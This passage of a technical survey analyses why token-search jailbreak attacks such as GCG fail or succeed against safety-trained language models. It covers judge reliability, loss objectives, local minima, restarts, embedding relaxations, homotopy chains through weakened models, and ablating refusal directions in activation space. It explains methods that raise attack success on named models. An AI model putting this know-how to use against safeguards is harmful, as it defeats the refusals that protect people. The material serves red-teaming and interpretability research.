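Judges that assess meaning also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers. Their F1 scores, which fall both when a judge flags harmless answers and when it misses harmful ones, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a second set of 330 answers with no explicit refusals, the lowest-scoring judge fell to 69.6%, and about a third of the answers it flagged were not successful jailbreaks.

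*A Coin Flip for Safety* found much worse results. Four judges did little better than chance on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless answers, according to human labels. The results probably differ from Mu's partly because of how the answers were selected. A judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, so the obvious refusals were gone and the only harmless answers left were ones that at least one judge had wrongly flagged. Judges may be reliable at spotting plain refusals but much less reliable on the borderline answers that attacks often produce.

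### How much of the difficulty comes from the objective

When Geisler and colleagues used an objective that scored whole answers for harmfulness, GCG's success rate rose on all five models tested. It rose from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B. The models were the same in both conditions, so stronger refusal can't explain the lower rates.

On Llama 3 8B, 65 of every 100 attacks failed with the prefix loss and 27 with the whole-answer objective, so changing the objective removed 58% of the failures. On Llama 2 7B, failures fell from 68 to 44 per 100, a drop of 35%. As a rough estimate, the choice of target caused between a third and three-fifths of the failures on these models, and those failures are not evidence that working suffixes were rare.

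The estimate is uncertain for three reasons. The same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so some of the extra successes may be harmless answers that exploited its mistakes, which would make the objective's share look too large. But scoring whole answers may still be an imperfect objective, and a better one might remove more failures. The two versions of GCG also ran for the same number of steps rather than with equal computation, although the whole-answer version was ahead on Llama 3 8B at most running times.

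When a model gives the target prefix and then declines, the objective has failed because the model still refused. Such cases are evidence that safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. They do not show that the later refusal is hard to overcome, because the search did not try to prevent it.

With the whole-answer objective, 44% of attacks still failed on Llama 2 7B and 27% on Llama 3 8B. These failures could be due to robust refusal or to a search that got stuck before finding a working suffix.

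## Local minima and restarts, with and without refusal

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck even when much better suffixes exist. If no single-token change lowers the loss, the suffix is a local minimum, and improving on it requires changing at least two tokens together. Getting stuck is evidence about refusal if safety training makes the loss landscape rugged, meaning that it has many local minima, but it may only be evidence about the search method if token searches get stuck on all kinds of tasks.

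### A two-token example

Suppose a prompt asks what a place is, and the search can choose the two words of the place's name. The target prefix is "It is a city". The table gives made-up losses for four names.

| First word | Second word "York" | Second word "Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| "Los" | 3.1 | 0.2 |

"New York" has a moderate loss because it is also the name of a state. Changing either word alone produces a name the model hasn't learned, and the loss rises to 3.1 or 2.6. Changing both gives "Los Angeles" and a loss of 0.2. If these were the only four names, "New York" would be a local minimum, and a search that accepted only single-word changes that lower the loss would never leave it.

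With a real vocabulary, the search has many more changes to try. A 20-token suffix with a 32,000-token vocabulary allows 640,000 single-token changes, and the suffix is a local minimum only if none of them lowers the loss. The search could then try changing two tokens at once, but there are about 195 billion ways to do that. The gradient can't find pairs like the one above, because a linear estimate just adds the predicted effects of the two separate changes.

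GCG can also stall before it reaches a local minimum, because it tests only several hundred changes per step and may keep missing the few that would help. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a run has reached a local minimum, though papers often use the term loosely for any point where a run stops improving. The original version of GCG can sometimes escape a shallow local minimum, because it moves to the best suffix in each batch even if that suffix is worse than the current one.

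### Why restarts help

The simplest remedy is to start again from a different suffix. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts at a request. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is 10% for one run, 65% for 10 runs and 96% for 30 runs. The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every request, but some requests are much harder than others.

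If the tenth run succeeds, working suffixes existed all along and the first nine runs missed them. Those failures show that the attack takes effort, but not that refusal is impossible to overcome. A low $p$ could mean either that working suffixes are rare or that they are common but most runs get stuck before reaching one.

Running one search for longer is often a poor use of computation. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% by splitting the same total number of steps across several shorter runs. However, part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing among the results.

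The effect of suffix length is another sign that searches get stuck on models that refuse. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that, beyond a certain length, longer suffixes ended with a worse loss on average, even though having more tokens to adjust should let the search reach a loss at least as low. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization.

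### Searches with no refusal to overcome

Searches also get stuck when there is nothing to refuse. The feature-visualisation searches in *ADAPT* targeted features inside Gemma 2 2B, which are directions in activation space that each respond to a particular kind of text, such as descriptions of magnets. The model doesn't have to answer in these searches, so refusal can't interfere.

The researchers wanted to know how much the result depended on the starting prompt and how much on chance. They had already run GCG from six starting prompts. Text generated by a model had led to the strongest activations on average, and a string of random tokens had led to the weakest. They then ran GCG three times from each of these two prompts on 50 features from the model's last three layers, favoring difficult features. Runs from the same prompt can diverge because GCG draws its candidates at random.

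The median gap between the strongest and weakest final activations from the same starting prompt was 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text from a dataset. If that highest activation was 100, three runs from one prompt might typically end at 50, 60 and 70.

The generated prompt beat the random one in 62% of comparisons. If each feature counts once, that is 31 out of 50, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 6% of the time. The researchers also picked the best and worst of six starts, so two ordinary starts would probably differ less. The starting prompt seems to matter, but this test is weak evidence that it does.

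*ADAPT* attributes the spread between runs to local minima, but some of it may arise because the runs were short. Each tested about 1,600 candidates, compared with roughly 256,000 in a standard GCG attack, so some may still have been improving when they ended. A larger comparison in the same study gives stronger evidence of local minima. The paper's own method, which starts from better prompts and keeps several separate searches going, beat the best of six GCG runs on 70.4% of 486 features, so GCG had missed better prompts for most of them.

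The starting point had a much larger effect in an older study of ordinary prompts. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 instructions, such as a request to name two ways to aerate soil, and collected 100 answers to each from Vicuna. They then used GCG to search for a different prompt that would make the same answers likely. They measured the distance between the original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$ as

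$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid p^*) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid p)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers to the original prompt. The distance is zero if both prompts make every answer equally likely.

GCG started either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, made after reading the answers (a warm start). The warm start ended closer to the original on 90% of the prompts. Cold-start GCG beat GPT-4's unoptimized guess on only 54% of prompts, while warm-start GCG improved on that guess on 92%. The model, loss and search method were the same, so the cold runs must have missed better prompts that the warm runs found. Neither version reached a distance of zero, although the original prompt has a distance of zero.

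The warm start probably helped more than *ADAPT*'s generated prompt because it was already close to a solution. GPT-4's guess kept much of the original instruction's meaning, while the generated prompt had no particular connection to the features.

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test with only one correct answer. They gave random inputs of one to ten tokens to a very small model trained on children's stories, recorded its scores for every possible next token, and tried to recover the exact input from those scores. GCG recovered 11.8% of 10,000 inputs. A method using a continuous relaxation, which blends tokens so that gradient descent can adjust them, recovered 79.5% with a similar limit on computing time.

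That method also periodically clears its record of past gradients and, less often, restarts from a random point. Without these resets, its success rate fell to 44.2%, which suggests that getting stuck is a large part of the difficulty even for a much better search. These rates don't translate directly to jailbreaks, because a harmful request may have many working suffixes. But every input in the test had a solution and the model had no reason to refuse, so whenever GCG failed, it was because its search didn't find a solution that existed.

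### With and without safety training

Refusal could still make a difficult search harder. Carlini and colleagues tried to make several models produce abusive phrases. These included a LLaMA model that was trained to chat but had no explicit safety training, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with fine-tuning meant to prevent such output. The table gives the success rates of the better of their two search methods, which predates GCG.

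| Position of the adversarial tokens | LLaMA chat model | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 61% | 8% |
| Before the question | 2% | 6% |

The search did far worse on the model with safety training when the tokens came after the question, and it almost always failed on both models when they came before it. The first result is expected if refusal made the search harder, but the second shows that a model without safety training can be just as hard to attack. The abusive phrases were probably less likely on Vicuna from the start, so its search may have had further to go even if it met no more local minima.

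Comparing two tasks on a single model avoids some of these problems. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) ran GCG for the same number of steps on two tasks. One was to get German answers to 30 English prompts, using a German sentence as the target prefix. The other was to get compliant answers to 22 harmful requests.

| Result | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
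| Answer in German | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Harmful request, no refusal phrase | 36.4% | 100% |
| Harmful request, judged harmful | 13.6% | 50% |

Getting past refusal was no harder than getting an answer in German when measured by phrase matching. It was much harder under the stricter judge, but that judge also requires harmful content, which the prefix loss doesn't measure. Neither comparison is quite fair, and the samples are small. Gemma's 13.6% is only three requests, and it is no higher than the top of the range that Akar measured across four models with no suffix.

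GCG failed to get German from Gemma in 63% of cases, though there is little reason to think Gemma was refusing to answer in German. When Akar changed the loss to match internal activations associated with German, the success rate rose from 36.7% to 86.7%, so most of the failures came from the objective. With the new loss, starting from "Please answer in German" instead of a meaningless string made little difference on any of four models. Success rates from the meaningless string were already between 87% and 100%, which left little room for improvement.

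### Why initial probability has to match

Akar did not match the initial probabilities of the German and compliant openings. No published study appears to have forced a single model to produce both neutral outputs and outputs it would normally refuse, with initial probabilities matched. Without such a study, it is hard to tell whether refusal makes the landscape more rugged or just makes the search start from a higher loss.

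Starting loss can vary widely with the choice of target. *FLRT* (2024) gives the probabilities of two compliant first words in Llama-3 8B's response to the same harmful request. They were 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which correspond to losses of 12.4 and 32.5. According to *FLRT*, the search should need much less effort for the likelier word. An attacker who chose the less likely word could therefore mistake a poor choice of target for strong refusal.

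Safety training can make a compliant opening unlikely even when the request is harmless. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured the loss on an opening that began with "Sure, here's" in response to a harmless request for a blog post. The loss varied widely between models and was extremely high for several versions with additional safety training. The paper suggests that their training data contained similar openings. A search for a prompt that elicits this opening would therefore start at a high loss on these models.

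The target's initial probability also affects searches on models that don't refuse. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely next one. They used GCG for all but the shortest prompts. On Falcon-7B, a base model, they succeeded for 97% of targets that were the next token in a Wikipedia passage. The success rate was 89% for targets among the model's 75 most likely tokens and 46% for targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking.

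However, among the targets they did reach in the last group, a token's initial rank had almost no relation to the prompt length required. Two targets can therefore start out equally unlikely and still differ greatly in difficulty. A fair test would need many matched pairs of neutral and compliant phrases, not just one.

Such a test would pair each compliant opening to a harmful request with a neutral opening that has the same initial loss on the same model. It would run the same search on both from the same starting suffixes, then compare the number of restarts needed and the spread between runs. If the compliant openings needed more restarts, that would suggest that refusal had made the landscape more rugged. If both needed about the same number, the low starting probability would be enough to explain the difficulty. Safety training may itself have caused that low probability, so equal difficulty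 would not mean that the training had no effect on the search.

A defence can also make the landscape more rugged without strengthening refusal. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds local traps, so that searches end at suffixes that either don't work or are easy to trace. According to the paper, strengthening refusal alone leaves the search largely intact. An attack on a model with this defence could get stuck repeatedly even if the model's safety training was shallow.

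## What smoothing the problem shows

Researchers sometimes smooth a token search by replacing it with a similar problem that has fewer obstacles, solving that one, and carrying the solution back to the original problem. This also helps diagnose why the search was hard, because if removing one feature makes it easy, that feature probably caused much of the difficulty.

Smoothing over inputs keeps the model fixed and lets each position in the suffix vary continuously, so it tests how much of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens. Smoothing over weights keeps the real tokens and changes the model, starting with a version that hardly refuses and gradually restoring its safety training. This tests how much difficulty the safety training adds.

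### Blends of tokens

A continuous relaxation fills each position in the suffix with a blend of tokens. If the tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_V$, the model receives

$$e = \sum_{v=1}^{V} w_v e_v, \qquad w_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{v=1}^{V} w_v = 1$$

A blend with all its weight on one token is exactly that token, but most other blends match no real token. The weights $w_v$ can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent can adjust every position at once in steps small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

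At the end, the search has to return to real tokens, for instance by keeping the token with the largest weight at each position. This can undo all its progress. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with one-dimensional embeddings at 0 and 3, and the loss at $x$ is $(x-1)^2$. The search starts from the token at 0, where the loss is 1. A blend of two-thirds of that token and one-third of the other lies at 1, where the loss is 0. But the token at 0 has the larger weight, so the search ends where it began, with a loss of 1. Researchers call this increase in loss the projection gap.

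### Attacks that never return to tokens

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) let the added embeddings take any values and fed them directly into open chat models instead of converting them back into tokens. Only someone running the model can do this. When they ran a separate attack for each request, they obtained an answer without a refusal phrase at some point in the search for at least 99.4% of requests on every model.

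On Llama-2, one version of the attack succeeded on 68.5% of requests when only the first answer containing the target text counted, but on 100% when every answer produced during the search counted. So the model could produce the target text without complying, even when the attack wasn't restricted to real tokens.

Optimizing embeddings directly makes the search easier, but it also allows a vast number of inputs that no text can produce and that safety training never covered, so these results don't isolate the effect of an easier search. The attack shows that refusal fails against arbitrary embeddings, but a model could fail this way even if no text suffix would jailbreak it.

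Images avoid part of this problem, because pixel values are close to continuous and users can send any image. Carlini and colleagues found that altering an image could easily make models that accept images produce harmful text, at a time when text attacks mostly failed. They suspected that better text attacks would eventually be as effective. However, safety training on text may not carry over fully to images, so weaker refusal, as well as an easier search, may explain why the image attacks worked.

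A comparison across many models gives a better idea of how much difficulty remains when attacks don't have to use real tokens. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran embedding attacks and six text attacks, including GCG, on 33 open models. The embedding attacks took about 5 seconds per request, and the text attacks together took 1,731 seconds. The gap overstates how much time using real tokens adds, since the text attacks tried 727 prompts per request between them.

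The models still ranked in much the same order for resistance to the embedding attacks as for the text attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across model families. This suggests that the restriction to real tokens isn't the only source of difficulty, since removing it should otherwise have removed the differences between models. But the models' responses to the harmful request with no attack predicted the order even better, with a correlation of 0.94. The remaining differences may therefore reflect how readily each model complies in general, rather than how hard its loss landscape is to search.

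### The return to real tokens

The projection gap also appears in tasks unrelated to refusal. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a search for an embedding that keeps a reasoning model writing until it reaches its length limit. When the researchers replaced the optimized embedding with the nearest real tokens, the loss typically returned to its level before optimization.

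Rounding to the nearest token can erase a small change to an embedding because there are gaps between tokens. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), small changes to the embeddings substantially altered the continuous representations on six tasks, but the nearest real token at every position was still the original one, so rounding would have erased the changes.

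*MEMSAD* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically, for attacks that plant text in an AI agent's memory and try to avoid a detector. It proves that this problem is NP-hard when the attacker must use real tokens. With continuous embeddings, the problem can be solved quickly within any region where the same parts of the network stay active. A network can have a huge number of these regions, so the relaxed problem as a whole may still be hard. The proven hardness comes from the choice of tokens, and the proof doesn't involve refusal.

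Early relaxations were poor attacks for this kind of reason. Carlini and colleagues tested one that produced the abusive phrase on Vicuna in at most 1% of cases. On GPT-2, which has no safety training, it succeeded in only 16% of cases, even with the adversarial tokens after the question. A token-by-token search reached 84% in the same setting.

### A relaxation that ends in real tokens

A relaxed search can avoid a sudden jump at the end by pushing each blend towards a single token as it runs. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) tested such a method on Llama-2 7B. It took about 2.5 minutes, against 81 for GCG on the same hardware, and its success rate was no lower. Running GCG afterwards did not help further, which suggests the projection gap was small.

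Both methods appear to have run for the same number of steps, so the relaxed search was faster because each step took less time. It adjusts every position after a single gradient computation, so GCG seems to have spent most of its 81 minutes testing candidates. Since both methods faced the same refusal, safety training can't explain the difference in time.

The paper concludes more broadly that safety training produces representations of refusal that are geometrically simple and easy for gradient methods to reach. The speed-up only weakly supports this, because relaxation can also perform better when no refusal is involved, as it did when Skapars and colleagues tried to recover hidden inputs.

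The comparison also uses a weak test of success, because Cakar and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase. A separate experiment on the same model tested losses based on internal activations. By this rule, GCG had a 76% success rate there after a short run, but 39% of answers to requests with no suffix also counted as successes. A trained classifier found no harmful answers in either case. The relaxed search may therefore be just as good as GCG at avoiding refusal phrases without either method obtaining much harmful content.

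Each long run also produced only one suffix per configuration. The team tested each suffix on many requests, which measures that suffix well but gives little information about how much the results would vary across repeated searches.

### Refusal-loss surfaces

Continuous embeddings also make it possible to draw part of the landscape. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, plotted what they called the refusal loss of Llama-2 and Vicuna, as part of an early method for detecting jailbreaks. For a prompt $x$, it is

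$$\phi(x) = 1 - P(\text{refusal} \mid x)$$

Despite its name, this is the probability that the model doesn't refuse. They estimated it by sampling several answers and checking them for refusal phrases.

To plot the refusal loss as a surface, they chose two random directions in embedding space, $u$ and $v$. They added the same shift, $\alpha u + \beta v$, to every token embedding in a prompt, measured the loss for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −0.02 and 0.02, and averaged the results over a set of prompts. The surface was steeper for harmful requests with GCG suffixes than for ordinary requests.

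Such a plot covers very little of the space that a search has to cross. It shows two dimensions, while Llama-2's embeddings have 4,096, and moving each token of a 20-token suffix separately would give 20 × 4,096 = 81,920. The plotted region isn't necessarily small in distance, because random vectors like these have a length of about √4,096 = 64, so a coefficient of 0.02 moves each token by about 1.3. But a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that matters, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, so the plot could easily miss a valley that leads to compliance.

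Averaging over prompts also tends to hide local minima, because they lie in different places for different prompts. The difference in steepness may have a simpler explanation than a rugged landscape. A model rarely refuses ordinary requests, so their refusal loss stays near 1 and varies little. A harmful request with a suffix that only just works is close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, so a slight shift can change whether the model refuses.

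These surfaces show the area around prompts that a search had already finished optimizing. They don't show the path there from an arbitrary starting suffix, which is where searches get stuck.

### A chain of models

Wang and colleagues smoothed the problem over the model's weights. They wrote the loss as $F(p, x)$, where $p$ is the weights and $x$ is the input. An ordinary attack keeps the weights fixed at their original values $p_0$ and looks for an input that makes $F(p_0, x)$ low. Unlike the input, which can only change by whole tokens, the weights can change by tiny amounts, so changing them gradually can link an easy version of the problem to the hard one.

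Mathematicians call such a continuous change from one problem to another a homotopy. The experiment used it as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original model to comply with harmful requests, and save the weights along the way as $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t$.
2. Find a suffix that works on one of the weakened models.
3. Start from that suffix when attacking a model closer to the original, and continue until a suffix works on $p_0$.

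A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose five suffixes, A to E, are arranged in a row so that each differs from its neighbours by one token. The table gives their losses on two models.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Original | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

On the original model, a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at A because B is worse. On the weakened model, the search can go from A to D. If it then starts from D on the original model, it finds E, which has a loss of 0.6. E always had that loss on the original model, but the search couldn't reach it from A.

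### The homotopy experiment

The team tested the chain on the same 200 harmful requests as GCG and scored the results with a trained judge. The table gives the success rates on the original models after 1,000 steps.

| Model | GCG | Chain of models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 63.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.0% | 76.5% |

At every stage, the chain used random token substitution, which had done worse than GCG when attacking the original models directly. Using gradients in the chain instead gave almost the same results, with success rates of 99.0% on Llama-2 and 77.5% on Llama-3. This suggests that the quality of the guidance hardly mattered once the search had a good starting point.

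The chain helped AutoDAN much less. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts instead of swapping arbitrary tokens. Its success rate rose from 61.5% to 68.5% on Llama-2 but fell from 19.5% to 14.5% on Llama-3. The paper suggests that AutoDAN's prompts lack variety, at least for Llama-3. Smoothing the problem may not help if the search can't produce the kind of text that a successful jailbreak needs.

The suffixes that the chain found worked on the original models, so GCG could have found them too. Comparing the two methods' failures therefore gives a minimum for how often GCG missed a working suffix. On Llama-2, GCG failed on 73 requests and the chain on one, so GCG missed a working suffix for at least 72 requests. On Llama-3, GCG failed on 82 and the chain on 47, so GCG missed one for at least 35. For the remaining Llama-3 requests, working suffixes may not exist or may just be harder to find.

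The step counts exclude failed attacks on intermediate models, whose results the team discarded, so the chain may have taken many more than 1,000 steps. This undermines the comparison of attack effort but not the conclusion that the suffixes existed.

### Real training checkpoints

Wang and colleagues made their chain by undoing the safety of a finished model, which may not retrace the path of the original safety training. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, used checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Most of their experiments concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model is processing. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions. The team attacked each checkpoint in turn, starting from the suffix found for the previous checkpoint.

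The attack aimed only to make the model begin its answer with one specified word. The objective therefore matched the measure of success, unlike in jailbreaks that optimize for a target prefix but are judged by whether the answer is harmful. The table gives the success rates on 50 examples against a defence called SecAlign. Both methods had the same total number of steps for each example.

| Model | GCG on the final model | GCG through the checkpoints |
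|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 84% |

This avoids the problem of uncounted steps, and the advantage is even larger than in the homotopy experiment. The team also replaced the checkpoints with weights interpolated linearly between the undefended and defended versions of Llama-3, and this chain succeeded on 90% of 20 examples. A gradual path between the two models was enough, even if it didn't follow the actual course of training.

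Yang and colleagues offer a rough explanation. Suppose one training step of size $\eta$ lowers a training loss $T$ and changes the weights from $p$ to $p'$. The attacker's loss for an input $x$ then becomes approximately

$$F(p', x) \approx F(p, x) - \eta\, \nabla_p F(p, x) \cdot \nabla_p T(p)$$

Training against an unwanted answer tends to make the two gradients point in opposite directions, so their dot product is negative and the attacker's loss rises. But if the step is small, the rise is small too, and a suffix that worked before will probably still work or need only a few changes. The argument also assumes that the best suffix changes continuously with the weights. Tokens are discrete, so the best suffix may sometimes jump to a very different string.

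In one small test on refusal, the team gave Llama-3 8B extra training to refuse harmful requests and attacked it with very short suffixes. Going through the checkpoints raised success from 56% to 68%, as measured by refusal phrases, and raised the average score on a stricter rubric from 0.34 to 0.50. However, the two attacks used different numbers of steps. The starting model had also already learned to refuse, so the checkpoints covered only the additional training. The test supports the homotopy result but adds little to it.

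### How safety training affects the search

Safety training may still affect the search even if suffixes exist that GCG misses. Wang and colleagues found that the models closest to the original, where the most safety training had returned, were consistently the hardest to attack, although they give no figures for this.

The prompt-injection results show the same effect more clearly. Standard GCG succeeded on every example with the undefended Llama-3, but on 6% with the defended version after 500 steps. An attack that used the checkpoints found working suffixes for 88% of examples on the defended model. The added training made most of these suffixes very hard to reach from the usual starting point, but it did not eliminate them.

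*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports a similar trend without harmful content, using a toy rule that forbids models to say the word "purple". GCG became harder to optimize as the researchers fine-tuned models to follow the rule and then trained them against attacks. Training a model against any output may make that output harder to find by search, whether or not the model treats the request as harmful.

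Yang and colleagues found that the attack needed few steps at the start of the chain of checkpoints, most in a middle stretch where the training updates were large, and fewer again near the end. An attack that starts from the previous checkpoint's suffix only has to make up for the latest changes to the weights, so its effort depends partly on how much the model has just changed. This is consistent with the finding that models near the original were the hardest to attack, because a model can be very hard to attack from an arbitrary suffix and still take few steps if the previous suffix almost works.

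The chain's success can't show whether safety training adds local minima or only raises the loss, because the chain both starts at a low loss and avoids some places where a direct search gets stuck.

On Llama-2 and Llama-3, safety training also seems to change which suffixes work, as well as making them harder to find. Wang and colleagues took 50 successful attacks on each original model and tried the suffixes on the weakened versions, which were supposed to be easier to jailbreak. Vicuna's suffixes usually still worked, but many of those for the two Llama models failed. If safety training only removed suffixes from a fixed set, every suffix that worked on the original models should also have worked on the weakened ones. Some of the failures, however, may be side effects of the fine-tuning, which in some trials produced models that gave the target prefix and no useful answer.

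## How refusal is laid out in activation space

Safety training makes working suffixes harder to find, but researchers can't tell from searches alone what the training changed inside the model. They can study this more directly by editing the model's activations, which requires no search over tokens. In many open models, editing activations along a single direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Other models keep refusing after such an edit, and researchers disagree about whether refusal has one mechanism or several.

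### The difference-in-means direction

The simplest way to look for a refusal direction is to compare averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set $H$ of 128 harmful instructions and a set $B$ of 128 harmless ones. For each layer $l$ and each template token $i$ after the instruction, they computed

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

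where $x_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. This is the difference-in-means direction.

Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), and two harmless ones have (2, −1) and (0, −3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction used in the earlier projection example. Directional ablation then moves both averages to the same point, (1.6, −1.2). This always happens, because the averages differ only along the direction that ablation removes. Individual prompts can still differ in other directions.

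Each combination of layer and template position gives one candidate direction. The team chose one direction per model by testing the candidates on held-out instructions. A good candidate prevented refusal when removed, caused refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

They then tested the chosen direction on new prompts, using directional ablation to suppress refusal and adding it to every token's activation at a single layer to cause refusal. The addition shifts the average harmless activation to where the average harmful one was. Both interventions worked on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

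### Ablation compared with GCG

The same team compared ablation with GCG on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that comes with a trained judge. GCG optimized a separate suffix for each request, while the ablation was the same for all of them. The table gives the success rates. The models had their default system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) except in the last column.

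| Model | No attack | GCG | Ablation | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | – | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Ablation did about as well as GCG on the two smaller Qwen models but worse on Llama-2, where most of the refusals came back when the system prompt was present. The single-direction result for Llama-2 therefore depends heavily on context. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the prompt's wording wasn't the whole explanation.

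### What the single-direction result claims

Arditi and colleagues write that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that removing the direction stops most refusals and adding it causes them. Many attention heads and MLPs can write to the same direction, so this doesn't mean that one part of the network computes refusal. Arditi and colleagues also say it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger". They describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction.

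Nor does the result mean that only one direction works. Suppose refusal depends entirely on the component along $r$, and an activation lies along $r$ with length $s$. Ablating a different direction whose cosine similarity with $r$ is $c$ leaves a component along $r$ of

$$(1 - c^2)\,s$$

At an angle of 45 degrees, $c^2$ is 0.5, so half the component along $r$ remains. If the model refuses only when more than half is present, this ablation stops the refusal. Two directions can each lie at 45 degrees to $r$ and at right angles to each other, so both would pass the test even though the model uses only $r$. A second direction that passes the test is therefore not enough to establish a second mechanism.

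### Directions found by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions without comparing averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent until it had two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction they add to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
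- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, while its behaviour on harmless requests stays the same.

The loss had a term for each requirement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

The first term is low if the model answers harmful requests with the direction removed. The second is low if it refuses harmless requests with the direction added. The third is low if removing the direction leaves its answers to harmless requests unchanged. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

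The optimized directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means or better, with fewer side effects. On the truthfulness test where Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the optimized directions reduced the drop by 40% on average. Some of the drop must therefore have come from other information mixed into the difference-in-means direction.

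### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They optimized $N$ basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to one another, so that every direction in the set

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

would have the two properties. This set is a refusal cone. With two basis vectors, it is a quarter of a plane and contains every direction between them. The coefficients can't be negative, because the opposite of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

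The team tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones. The team suggests this is because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leaves more room for distinct directions.

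A cone could appear even if refusal relied on a single mechanism. If a single direction $r$ lay equally close to all $N$ basis vectors, ablating one of them would remove $1/N$ of the component along $r$, which is half for a two-dimensional cone and a fifth for a five-dimensional one. The weakest directions would therefore lose their effect as the cone gained dimensions, much as they did in the experiment.

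Another test, on Gemma 2 2B, gives better evidence that the directions have different effects. The researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. With few samples, this worked better than using one direction and randomly sampling the same number of answers, which suggests that different directions help with different requests. With many samples, the randomness of the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

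### Orthogonal directions and independence

If $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers receive the altered activation, and what they add along $r$ may depend on the component along $v$ that was removed.

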